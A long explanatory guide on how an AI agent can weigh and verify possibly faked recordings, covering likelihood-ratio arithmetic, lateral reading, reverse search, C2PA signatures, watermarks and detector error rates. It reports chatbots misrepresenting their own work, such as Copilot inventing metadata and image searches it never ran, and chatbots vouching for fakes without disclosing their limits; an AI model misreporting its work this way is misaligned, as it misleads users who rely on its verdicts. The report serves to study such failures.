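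Like Atencia-Linares and Artiga, Fallis compares fakes to harmless snakes that look venomous. If king snakes move into a valley where the similar but venomous coral snakes live, bright stripes become a poorer sign of venom, even though the coral snakes are as venomous as before. In every row of the table, the agent receives four genuine clips, but the ratio falls from 201 to 3 as fakes become more common. A truthful person with a genuine recording can therefore prove less with it.

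The loss depends on how well the observer can tell real from fake. A snake expert who can tell the two species apart loses nothing when king snakes arrive. Similarly, *f* should include only the fakes that would pass the checks an agent has already made, so an agent with better tools can have a lower *f* for the same clip.

Unlike Skyrms's measure, Fallis's usefully leaves out what the viewer believed beforehand. A ratio of 3 raises the probability of the finance-chief claim by less than four percentage points, but it would raise a claim that started at 50% to 75%. An agent should therefore report the ratio and the prior separately. A user who knows the chief well and starts at 10% can then apply the same ratio and arrive at 25%.

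In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept Fallis's account of the loss but deny that it is a serious threat. In their example, a video of a politician committing a crime has a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes and 50% afterwards. The odds drop from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio falls to a ninth of its old value, whatever the prior was. They reply that trusting videos could still be worthwhile even if most were fake, provided the fakes were mostly harmless clips of funny cats. That may be true, but the fact that acting on a fake cat video would do little harm is no reason to think that a particular one is real.

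In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) worry about fakes that cost nothing and match authentic media in every respect. They argue that the evidence that deepfakes exist is enough to defeat the ordinary presumption in favour of digital media. But a recording can lose that presumption and still be evidence. In the finance-chief calculation, the clip triples the odds even though we assume the agent can't hear any difference between a genuine clip and a fake. The clip would become worthless only if genuine clips were negligibly rare compared with fakes. Diamantis and colleagues give a good reason to think this could happen in some places, since the parties to a lawsuit have strong incentives to submit fakes.

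### What makes a fake likely

Estimating *f* from the number of fakes in circulation is a mistake, as Harris (2022) shows in *Real Fakes*. In the paper's example, genuine footage emerges of a politician using a slur. No fake of this kind exists, but only because the politician's opponents dropped their plan to make one when the real footage appeared. People who believed the footage formed a true belief, but they could very easily have been watching the forgery instead.

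Harris also argues that the threat depends on the propensity of fakes to appear, not only on whether people are able to make them. This propensity reflects people's ability and motivation to put convincing fakes into a channel and to remove them. For example, a clip of a politician saying something bland is much safer to believe than one of the politician using a slur, even though both are equally easy to fake.

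For the finance chief, this means asking who would gain from this particular clip and how easily they could reach the agent, which general statistics on fakes don't show. A motive to fake doesn't settle the matter alone, because where some people would forge a scandal, others may leak a real one. If a company's staff are angry enough to forge recordings, they are probably also angry enough to leak them, so *g* and *f* rise together. A bland remark is safe to believe mainly because genuine recordings of such remarks usually come from routine sources, such as the company's own conference video, so *g* is high, while hardly anyone bothers to make a fake.

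### Nobody knows the fake rate

One objection is that these values of *f* are all made up, since no agent can look up the chance that someone will forge a particular confession and send it to a particular inbox. If *f* is a guess, then 5.8% is also a guess, and the decimal place makes it look more precise than it is.

That is true of the decimal point, but an agent often doesn't need to know *f* precisely. Suppose it is confident only that *f* is between 0.003 and 0.03. The resulting probability ranges from about 13.5% to 3.3%. The admission is unlikely at both ends, so the agent can say without settling on a figure that the clip doesn't establish it.

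The agent can also work backwards from the conclusion. For the admission to be more likely than not, the ratio would have to exceed 49, so *f* would have to be below about 1 in 2,400. If the agent had estimated 1 in 100, its estimate would have to be too high by a factor of 24 for its conclusion to change. If it had instead estimated 1 in 10,000, it would have concluded with 80% probability that the chief said it. That conclusion would reverse if fakes were just over four times as common as the agent thought, which is an easy mistake to make about anonymous clips. The conclusion that the chief said it is therefore much more fragile than the conclusion that the chief probably didn't.

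An agent that is unsure of *f* should average the possible values of *f* and then use the formula, rather than average the answers from each value. Suppose it thinks *f* is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average is 0.00505, which gives a ratio of about 5 and a probability of 9%. Averaging the two answers, 80% and 5.8%, would give 43%. That is too high because a clip is about 20 times as likely to arrive if *f* is 0.01, so its arrival is evidence that fakes are common.

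Sometimes the rate can be measured. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend testing how often convincing results appear when there is nothing to find. A due-diligence firm could count how many past deals attracted an anonymous recording of a confession even though later audits cleared the seller. If 3 of 600 such deals had, the estimate of *f* would be 0.005. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be half or double that, but the estimate would still narrow the range considerably.

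An agent needs some information about reliability, because the formula can do harm without it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares ways for an agent to decide which of several conflicting statements to keep in its memory. When the system treated every source as equally reliable, Bayesian updating scored 67.1, worse than keeping the latest statement, which scored 73.5. When the system had accurate ratings of each source's reliability, Bayesian updating scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the latest. An agent on the open web won't have perfect ratings, but the comparison is a good argument against using one value of *f* for every recording. Rough values for different channels should do better.

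### Can a language model do this reliably?

The arithmetic is trivial compared with judging the inputs. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested this with agents that search for evidence and predict events. When asked directly for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, a model gave answers that were too extreme and often had the wrong sign, so that evidence against an outcome counted in favour of it. The model did better when asked separately how typical the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't.

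Even so, the explicit calculation did worse than letting the agent revise its own estimate as it went along. On 80 questions, the agent's own revisions scored 70.4 on an index where 100 is perfect, compared with 65.7 for the best version of the calculation and 63.1 for the prior alone. Overlapping search results were part of the difficulty, and the best version gave each piece of evidence only about a third of its calculated weight. A single anonymous clip is a simpler problem, but the result is still a reason not to let a formula with poor inputs overrule an agent's judgement. The formula is more useful for finding which input the judgement depends on, and how wrong that input would have to be to change the judgement.

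Unaided judgement has its own faults, though. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models deciding whether to convict a defendant came close to Bayesian updating overall, but were swayed by the order of the evidence, which should make no difference. Their probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. They also convicted more often when the evidence formed a coherent story, and telling them to follow Bayes' theorem didn't remove these deviations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, made updates of about the right size early in a series of games, but its later updates were increasingly too small.

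A forged confession is likely to be a coherent story, so an agent that estimates *f* after hearing it may well set *f* too low. The agent can reduce this risk by writing down the claim, the prior and a range for *f* before it opens the file, and by doing the multiplication in code.

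## Tracing where a recording came from

Tracing where a recording came from can spare an agent from estimating *f*. If the finance chief's confession appears in a voice actor's portfolio, the agent can be nearly sure the clip is fake, however rare such forgeries are.

Professional fact-checkers have a fairly settled way of tracing things, and an agent can run it as six steps:

1. Write down exactly what the item is supposed to show.
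2. Leave the page and find out what others say about its source.
3. Look for the earliest copy.
4. Compare the claimed place and time with what is visible.
5. Identify the person who made the recording and, if possible, get in touch.
6. Record every step, including those that found nothing.

### Stating the claim

A caption such as "Maduro lands in New York this morning" contains claims about a person, a place, a time and an event, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. The agent should list these claims before it searches, because each needs different evidence.

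*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that includes this step and is modelled on fact-checkers' habits. A model rewrites a messy social media post as a claim that makes sense by itself, lists who, what, where, when and why, and writes search queries from the result. One post said that a photograph showed a "Muslim congresswoman" training at an Al Qaeda camp. The software inferred whom the post meant and found that the picture dated from 1978, four years before she was born, which the photograph alone could not have shown.

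Stating what a recording is supposed to show proves nothing by itself, but stating it carelessly misdirects every later search. If a user sends a clip with no caption and asks whether it's real, the agent should ask what the clip is supposed to show, or say which interpretation it assumed.

### Leaving the page

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people judge live websites: ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task compared articles about bullying from two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which had perhaps 200 to 500, had split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers rated the Academy more reliable, while five historians wouldn't choose and 60% of the students preferred the College.

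Most of the historians and students stayed on the College's site and read it carefully. The article had an abstract, references and a doctor's byline, and seven historians mentioned the references as a sign of quality. The fact-checkers left after 32 seconds on average to find out about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader moves sideways across browser tabs instead of down the page. One checker left after eight seconds and, when he came back, recognised the article's advice not to single out any group as a coded reference to gay pupils and others who are often bullied.

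In another task, the participants looked at minimumwage.com, which presented itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels was behind both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

Leaving a page early helps an agent because the first account it reads then comes from someone other than the party it is investigating. It saves little time, since an agent can read a whole page in a moment. One historian searched for a site's name as separate words and got a page of results that the organisation itself had published. To avoid this, an agent should exclude the site's own domain, and the domains of any sister sites, from its search.

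The study was small, and its fact-checkers worked for well-regarded organisations, so it doesn't show how much lateral reading would help other people. The technique also works only if somebody has already looked into the source. The checkers used Wikipedia, newspapers and a site that tracks front groups, none of which will cover an account opened yesterday. Even a source with a good reputation can share a picture that isn't genuine.

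### Finding the earliest copy

Reverse image search looks for copies of a picture by matching colours, shapes and textures. For a video, the agent can search with several still frames. One old copy can be enough to disprove a caption. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* dated a clip of people tearing down a Maduro billboard to July 2024 or earlier, so the clip could not show a reaction to his capture in January 2026.

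The earliest copy an agent finds shows only that the recording is at least that old. An older copy may exist in a private chat or a deleted post, so the account that posted the earliest copy found isn't necessarily the creator's.

Chatbots have often failed at this search. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which showed seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked for the location, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and then searched for those words. One confused a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because the same description fits both. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, sometimes ran real image searches and got all three details right for just over a quarter of its photographs.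 Those models are now more than a year old, but a developer should still check that an agent calls its image-search tool rather than just searching for a description of the picture.

GPT-5 also called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, partly because it hadn't found the picture in any reputable outlet. A proper search would probably have found copies. But if a bystander posted a clip an hour ago, failing to find it elsewhere is almost no evidence that it's fake, even after a proper search.

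Text searches are also worth running. In the collection that Papadopoulos and colleagues built from posts on X, 79.4% of the useful excerpts came from text searches and 20.6% from image searches. But half of the articles they retrieved were newer than the post being checked, so an agent checking a fresh post should expect to find less, and should repeat the search the next day if the answer can wait.

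### Checking the place and time

Language models can be good at recognising places. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reviews 500 trials from June 2025, in which one ChatGPT model clearly did best, but the image-search tool Google Lens beat most of the other models.

Pictures without landmarks or readable signs are much harder to locate. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,455 photographs of this kind from 80 countries. The best models named the right country about 78% of the time, but their median error was almost 900 kilometres. No model got the time of day right in more than 34% of cases, so an agent shouldn't rely on a model's estimate of when a picture was taken.

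It can more usefully test a time that somebody has claimed. *GT-Loc* (2025) describes an algorithm that calculates where the sun should have been at the claimed time and place and compares this with the shadows. The main relation is simple:

shadow length = height of the object / tan(elevation of the sun)

At midday in Caracas in early January, the sun is about 57° above the horizon, and a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 1.2 metres long toward the north. In early July, the shadow is about 0.4 metres long and points south. If the agent can work out from the buildings which way is north, it can detect July footage with a caption that dates it to January.

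Measuring shadows wouldn't have helped with the pro-Maduro march from November 2025 that people shared as footage from 4 January. The midday shadow in Caracas is about 1.0 metre in mid-November, and nobody could reliably measure the 20-centimetre difference between the two dates in a moving crowd, especially without knowing the hour.

*GT-Loc* notes that working out the hour from the sun's position requires the date, the location and the compass direction, even when that position is known exactly. Early methods also needed a visible sky and exact coordinates, according to *GTPred* (2026). Weather records are also limited. Heavy rain in a clip contradicts a claimed date with no recorded rain, but a clear sky fits most days of the year.

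An agent can usually learn more from a mismatch than from a match. A forger can look up the weather and ask an image generator for the right square at the right time of day, so a picture that passes all these checks may still not have come from a camera.

### Finding the person who recorded it

The person who filmed a clip may have the original file and the footage from just before and after. An agent can start tracing a clip by reading the uploader's profile and earlier posts. PolitiFact found the earliest known version of a fake video of grateful Venezuelans on a TikTok account that had shared other AI-generated videos, including fake clips of Trump. That history is good evidence that the video was fake, though an account that posts fakes can also post real videos.

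Contacting the source of a recording usually takes a human. An agent with permission to send messages can ask for the original file, but many people would ignore a request from a machine. The request can also do harm, for example by drawing attention to somebody who secretly filmed a police beating. If only a phone call or a visit to the scene would settle the matter, the agent should give a person a short list of questions to answer. The agent has to judge any reply as it would any other testimony.

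### Keeping a record

In the Tow Center test, Microsoft's Copilot was asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It reported checking the metadata, searching with three image tools and looking through copyright records, and concluded that John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. CJR found that Copilot had invented these checks.

The software that runs the tools should therefore write the record, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. For each step, the software should save the query, the time, the result and a copy of the page, because posts disappear. It should also distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed to run.

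*Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that agents also need a set behaviour for when they find no evidence or conflicting evidence. Without one, an agent may present a guess as a finding.

### The fake photographs of Maduro's capture

The picture of Maduro leaving an aircraft under guard is a useful test of these steps because its creator came forward. In *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* (2026), AFP interviewed Ian Weber, a self-described "AI video art enthusiast" living in Spain. He had asked Google's image generator for a grainy photo of Maduro detained by American forces. He cropped out the visible watermark and posted the image on X within 20 minutes of Trump's announcement, from an account with fewer than 100 followers. When users asked Grok whether the image was authentic, Grok sometimes told them it was.

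One picture was shared as a real photograph of Nicolás Maduro in American custody. The most widely shared version looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker, which makes AI harder to detect. EBU Spotlight's checkers found a clearer copy, in which Google's tool detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI adds to its output (*Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, 2026). By 4 January, Misbar had traced the picture to a likely first poster whose profile mentioned AI video art (*Fake and Misleading Images*, 2026). An agent with an image-search tool could have traced it that far.

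AFP's reporter also obtained a screenshot of the prompt. Weber's claim is convincing because it fits both the watermark and the trail of copies. Alone, it would have been weak evidence, since anybody can say they made a famous picture.

Clothes that differ from those in official pictures are weak evidence of a fake, because genuine images from the same day can differ too. Later on 3 January, Trump posted a photograph that he said showed Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima in a grey tracksuit, and EBU Spotlight pointed out that the clothes differed from those in the fakes. But SEE Check's *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro's Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets* cites Reuters as reporting that videos of his arrival in the US that day show him in a light blue hoodie.

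Misbar also counted a Drug Enforcement Administration badge against the picture, because reports said the army's Delta Force carried out the operation. Yet PolitiFact notes that an authentic picture shows Maduro with the agency's head. Misbar reached the right conclusion, but the badge was a bad reason for it. Early reports of a secret operation leave a lot out, so an AI agent shouldn't treat a detail they don't mention as a contradiction.

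Timing gave a better argument, but only against one version of the claim. CBS News found a video made from the fake picture and posted at about 6:30 a.m., 12 hours before a person in shackles left the plane carrying Maduro, so the video can't show that arrival. Timing alone doesn't rule out that it showed soldiers moving him between aircraft that morning.

A second picture, of Maduro in white clothes aboard a military plane, has no known creator. Lead Stories' *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced* (2026) found no official or otherwise credible source for it. CBS News ran the picture through two detectors and got conflicting results. According to CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026), analysts at the New York Times were suspicious of the plane's two rows of windows, which matched no aircraft they could identify.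 An agent with this evidence should report that the picture is probably fake and that its origin is unknown.

The Times published neither of these pictures but did publish Trump's, although it was badly cropped and the paper had no foolproof way to authenticate it. The editors reasoned that the president's decision to post it was news even if the picture was fake. An agent can use the same approach and report that Trump posted the picture and says it shows Maduro aboard the Iwo Jima, which is true whether or not the picture is genuine.

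### Testing agents on whether the scene is true

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tests how well models can investigate a picture without a caption. Its benchmark, EviLens, has 10,174 images, which experts labelled "supported" or "refuted" according to whether the depicted situation is factual. The method used to make an image doesn't affect its label, so an AI-generated picture of a real event can be "supported". Refuted images include real people at meetings that never happened and scoreboards with the wrong result.

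The researchers also built EviScene, an agent that can inspect parts of an image, search the web, look for matching pictures and read pages. They gave the same 1,527 test images to models that answered directly from the image and to models working as this agent. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and method | Supported images accepted | Refuted images rejected | Balanced accuracy | Right verdict with sufficient evidence |
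|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | 79.6% | 72.2% | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, agent | 83.8% | 72.4% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 28.7% | 96.5% | 62.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agent | 29.7% | 95.1% | 62.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent before training | 51.2% | 93.5% | 72.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent after training | 80.1% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 52.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it. It gives both kinds of error equal weight even though 1,150 of the test images were refuted and 377 were supported. A system that rejected everything would get 75% of its verdicts right, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

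The last column, which Wang and colleagues call the Strict Evidence Sufficiency Rate, is the share of all images for which the system gave both the right verdict and reasons that were enough to establish the decisive fact. A dated page showing that the meeting never took place would be enough, unlike a remark such as "This looks staged."

When answering directly, GPT-5.5 was right about 1,130 images and gave sufficient evidence for 56. As an agent, it was right about 1,149 and gave sufficient evidence for 771. Part of this gap is because a model that can't search can cite only the image and its memory. The gap still matters to users, because they can check a verdict only if it comes with evidence. Even as an agent, GPT-5.5 got about a quarter of the images wrong and was right without sufficient evidence on another quarter.

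Giving a model tools to investigate an image doesn't necessarily reduce excessive doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 70% of the supported images with or without tools, although the agent was instructed that an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that an event is fake. Training raised the share of supported images that the much smaller Qwen model accepted from half to 80%, but the model also rejected fewer of the refuted ones. Web search was its most useful tool. Removing it lowered the share of images with a right verdict and sufficient evidence from 52.3% to 35.9%, while removing image retrieval lowered it to 40.0%.

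The researchers blocked fact-checking sites, which makes the test a reasonable imitation of checking something new. In other ways it is less realistic. They generated about four-fifths of the test images themselves, and the agent had to choose "supported" or "refuted", with no option to say it couldn't tell. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the AI models under test, also judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

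### Full Fact's trial of chatbots

From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was checking, just before it published each article and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

In ten of the 33, a model misidentified the place, date or event in genuine footage or photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. An answer this specific looks carefully traced, so an agent that receives one from another AI tool should open the supposed original before relying on the answer.

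About 14 more errors involved a model accepting fake or edited pictures and videos as real. The only opposite error came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Because Full Fact mostly asked about false or miscaptioned items, the models had few opportunities to make that mistake, so this doesn't show that chatbots rarely dismiss genuine recordings.

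OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the company's programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel few people use. It also said that the claims were "consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website.

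OpenAI's point about links is strong, because a model that can't open a link may be judging a video from the text around it. The complaint about developer channels matters less here, since developers often build agents through those channels. Google's retest is weak evidence, because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company and many of the fact checks were already online. Full Fact had seen models correct themselves by citing its articles. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors without knowing how many questions were asked.

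Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used known false narratives. They rebutted these more often than the AI summaries in search engines did. The results probably differed from Full Fact's trial because published rebuttals of the propaganda already existed, whereas Full Fact asked its first questions before its own articles existed.

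## Reading signatures, watermarks and detector scores

Tracing finds little if nobody has published a recording before, and the finance chief's confession went straight to the agent's inbox. The agent can still check the file for a signed record of its history or an invisible watermark that an AI company added when its model produced the clip. If it finds neither, it makes sense to run a detector next, because a detector's score is usually weaker evidence than a signature or watermark.

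### What a signature proves

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators that follow the standard attach a *manifest* to a file. This is a list of statements about what made the file, when, and which edits followed. The process has three steps:

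1. The camera or program computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the data it covers change.
2. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key.
3. The recipient's software, called a validator, computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks that the signature came from a trusted signer.

If every check succeeds, the agent knows whose key signed the file and that the protected parts haven't changed since, but the statements in the manifest could still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. The simplest way to exploit this is to display an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature would be valid, and the manifest would correctly state that a camera took the picture.

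*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes a related trick. A forger takes a screen capture of an AI-generated image, which does not carry over the original manifest. The forger then signs the capture with a certificate stolen from somebody's device and adds a statement that it came from a camera. A validator can catch this only if the owner has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

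A validator can report a signature as valid even after the signing certificate has been revoked. Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that, months later, one approved validator still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, because C2PA's rules make checking for revoked certificates optional.

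Some details in a signed file may be unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS coordinates outside the signed part so that people can remove them for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in a signed photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace the timestamp, since nothing in the signed data refers to it. An agent that needs to know where and when someone took a picture should therefore still check the recorded location and time against shadows and buildings in the picture and against older copies.

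Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They are right that a valid signature doesn't prove a recording is genuine. But their attacks show what a capable forger can do, and most forgers won't have a working signing key, so a valid signature from a broadcaster's own server still makes a fake much less likely. The agent should check for itself whether the signing certificate has been revoked, and treat the date, place and description in the manifest as claims made by the signer.

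Where the signing took place also matters. Young and colleagues explain that a company can guard the keys on its own servers, whereas the owner of a PC can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones fall in between, because an outside service can often verify that nobody has tampered with the signing program. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can show how secure the signing device was, so an agent can give less weight to a manifest from a poorly protected one.

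A missing manifest usually means very little. Most cameras don't add one, and a screenshot or an upload to some social media sites removes it. A broken manifest is almost as ambiguous, because saving a photograph in a different format changes the hash even if the picture looks identical. Signatures can also stop validating over time. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later because a certificate had expired, although nobody had changed the file. An agent that treated this failure as evidence of forgery would reject a genuine official record.

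### What a watermark shows

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the manifest. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is the most widely used. As *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains, a program called an encoder slightly changes an image after it has been generated, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern those changes leave. Because the encoder works on finished output, other companies can add it to their own generators. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

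In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Apple is due to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

When the decoder finds a mark, a participating company's tool very probably generated or edited the file. In DeepMind's own test of one image version, the decoder found 99.72% of marks even under the worst alteration tested, and wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% of unmarked images. A positive result was therefore about 1,000 times as common among marked images as among unmarked ones. Google supplies that version to partners, so the public website may do better or worse.

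A SynthID mark can come from a small AI edit, so Simons goes too far in writing that it almost guarantees that AI generated the file. Young and colleagues describe how someone could discredit a genuine photograph by erasing something trivial in an AI editor, which adds a genuine AI watermark to the saved picture. A tool that reads only the watermark will then report that the picture is AI-made. If the manifest survives, it may show which part changed and include a small copy of the original. Otherwise the agent should look for an earlier, unmarked copy before it rejects the picture.

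Forgers can sometimes copy a watermark from one file to another, though Young and colleagues consider this difficult. Removing a watermark is easier, and they cite research in which people did so almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They expect skilled attackers to be able to remove watermarks made by even the best systems.

A forger can avoid watermarks by using a generator that doesn't add them. OpenAI says its checker may also find no signal in the company's own output, for example when a file has been heavily compressed, was made before the company added watermarks, or is an audio clip that is too short.

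Finding no watermark in the finance-chief clip would barely change the probability that the chief made the admission. Suppose one fake in five came from a participating company's voice generator, and the mark survived in half of those. The decoder would then find a mark in 10% of fakes. Removing those ten fakes from the 104 clips in the earlier calculation would leave 94. The chief made the admission in 5.8 of those 94, so the probability would rise from 5.8% to only 6.2%.

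Agents also can't send every picture they meet to Google's website, because it limits daily use and its terms ban bulk checking by software. OpenAI lets programs check files for OpenAI's own signals, but this helps only with that company's output.

### NewsGuard's test with Sora videos

Many people skip the specialised tools and ask a chatbot whether a video is real. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested how well this works. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes how the company's analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make a video of each of 20 false claims. Sora adds a visible logo that moves around the frame. The analysts removed it with a free online tool, then showed both versions of each video to three chatbots, asking "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

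| Chatbot | Missed without the logo | Missed with the logo | Disclosed that it couldn't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Each miss rate is based on 40 answers. Refusals counted as misses, which is a little harsh, since a chatbot that declines to judge hasn't vouched for a fake. But the chatbots often did vouch for fakes. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a fabricated arrest of a six-year-old immigrant as consistent with or confirmed by news reports. Even with the logo visible, Grok attributed one video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

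The low rates of disclosure are arguably worse than the misses. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, yet ChatGPT rarely told users this. An agent that consults another model should find out which tool, if any, the model used. If the model only looked at the frames, its answer that "this appears authentic" is almost no evidence that the recording is real.

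Gemini did much better on images from Google's own generator. It identified all five that NewsGuard tried, even after the analysts removed the visible marks. Google attributes this to SynthID. Five images are too few to give a rate, but the contrast is what one would expect if Gemini was detecting a hidden mark in Google's images and had nothing similar to detect in Sora's videos.

NewsGuard's test contained no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The test also used models from January. OpenAI and Google have since expanded their watermark checks, so a current agent with access to them may do better on files that still contain a watermark. The visible logo seemed to prompt the chatbots to search more thoroughly for fact checks of the claim. An agent should do that search whether or not it sees a logo. All 20 claims were already known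 to be false, so an agent could have rejected them without deciding how the videos were made.

### What detectors get wrong

Detectors learn to separate genuine from synthetic files by training on examples of both. Some look for regular patterns that image generators leave in fine detail, and others test how well a generator can rebuild the picture. The output is usually a score, and the user or developer chooses a threshold above which the software flags a file. A score of 0.9 means that the file resembles the fakes from training more than most files do, not that there is a 90% chance it is fake. The score's value as evidence depends on how often genuine files score that high.

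This approach becomes less reliable as generators change. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) evaluates 20 detectors against ten image generators released over the past four years and reports that accuracy fell over time from 99.5% to 76%. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's detectors could reach about 95% on known generators if nobody has altered the file to fool them, but they call this speculation based on the company's analyses so far. The figures are compatible because a forger can choose a generator that is new to the detector.

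Material that has circulated online is even harder for detectors to judge, because apps compress and resize it. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which detectors did substantially worse after such processing. On the best-known collection of fakes from social media, which dates from 2024, open-source detectors lost roughly half their score on a standard measure and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

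False alarms get less attention, but they can make a detector useless. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested 12 image detectors (11 published ones and their own variant of one of these) on 9,115 smartphone photographs and on a 2026 collection of real and AI-generated images. Given one fake and one genuine image from the 2026 collection, the best detector scored the fake higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and five of the 12 did worse than chance.

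The false alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper set it at the point where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine images. The detector UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the phone photographs when they found that point using older fakes, but 39.1% when they used the 2026 collection. With the newer thresholds, the 12 detectors wrongly flagged between 17% and 91% of genuine photographs, and the one with the lowest false alarm rate was among those that did worse than chance at spotting fakes.

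If an insurer's agent ran UnivFD with the newer threshold on 1,000 genuine photographs of dented cars, it would flag about 390 as fake. With the older threshold it would flag two, but miss nearly every modern fake. A threshold between the two wouldn't help much. When von Stryk and Keuper limited false alarms on the 2026 collection to 5%, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

These were research detectors, and a commercial product retrained every month should do better. Most of the phone photographs also came from models released before 2018. Newer phones use AI to sharpen and combine exposures, which could cause more false alarms, although von Stryk and Keuper didn't find more false alarms on the newer phones they had for most detectors. Their results still give an agent good reason to ignore a developer's advertised accuracy unless the developer tested the detector on recent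 fakes and on genuine files like the one in question.

Detectors may also have a limit that retraining can't remove. *Certification of Real Images* argues that a generator can sometimes reproduce a real picture exactly, in which case nothing in the picture can show where it came from. It proposes certifying only images that a generator can't reproduce faithfully, with a threshold that lets through at most 1% of generated images. Most ordinary detectors become useless at that 1% limit. Even the strongest, with 93% accuracy, could certify almost no genuine images.

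The new method works better, but it is becoming less useful. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 resisted reproduction by a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 resisted generators from 2024. Such a certificate would be decent evidence that a picture is real, but an agent could get one for only about one picture in 40 or 50. The lack of one would be almost no evidence either way.

### Putting the signals together

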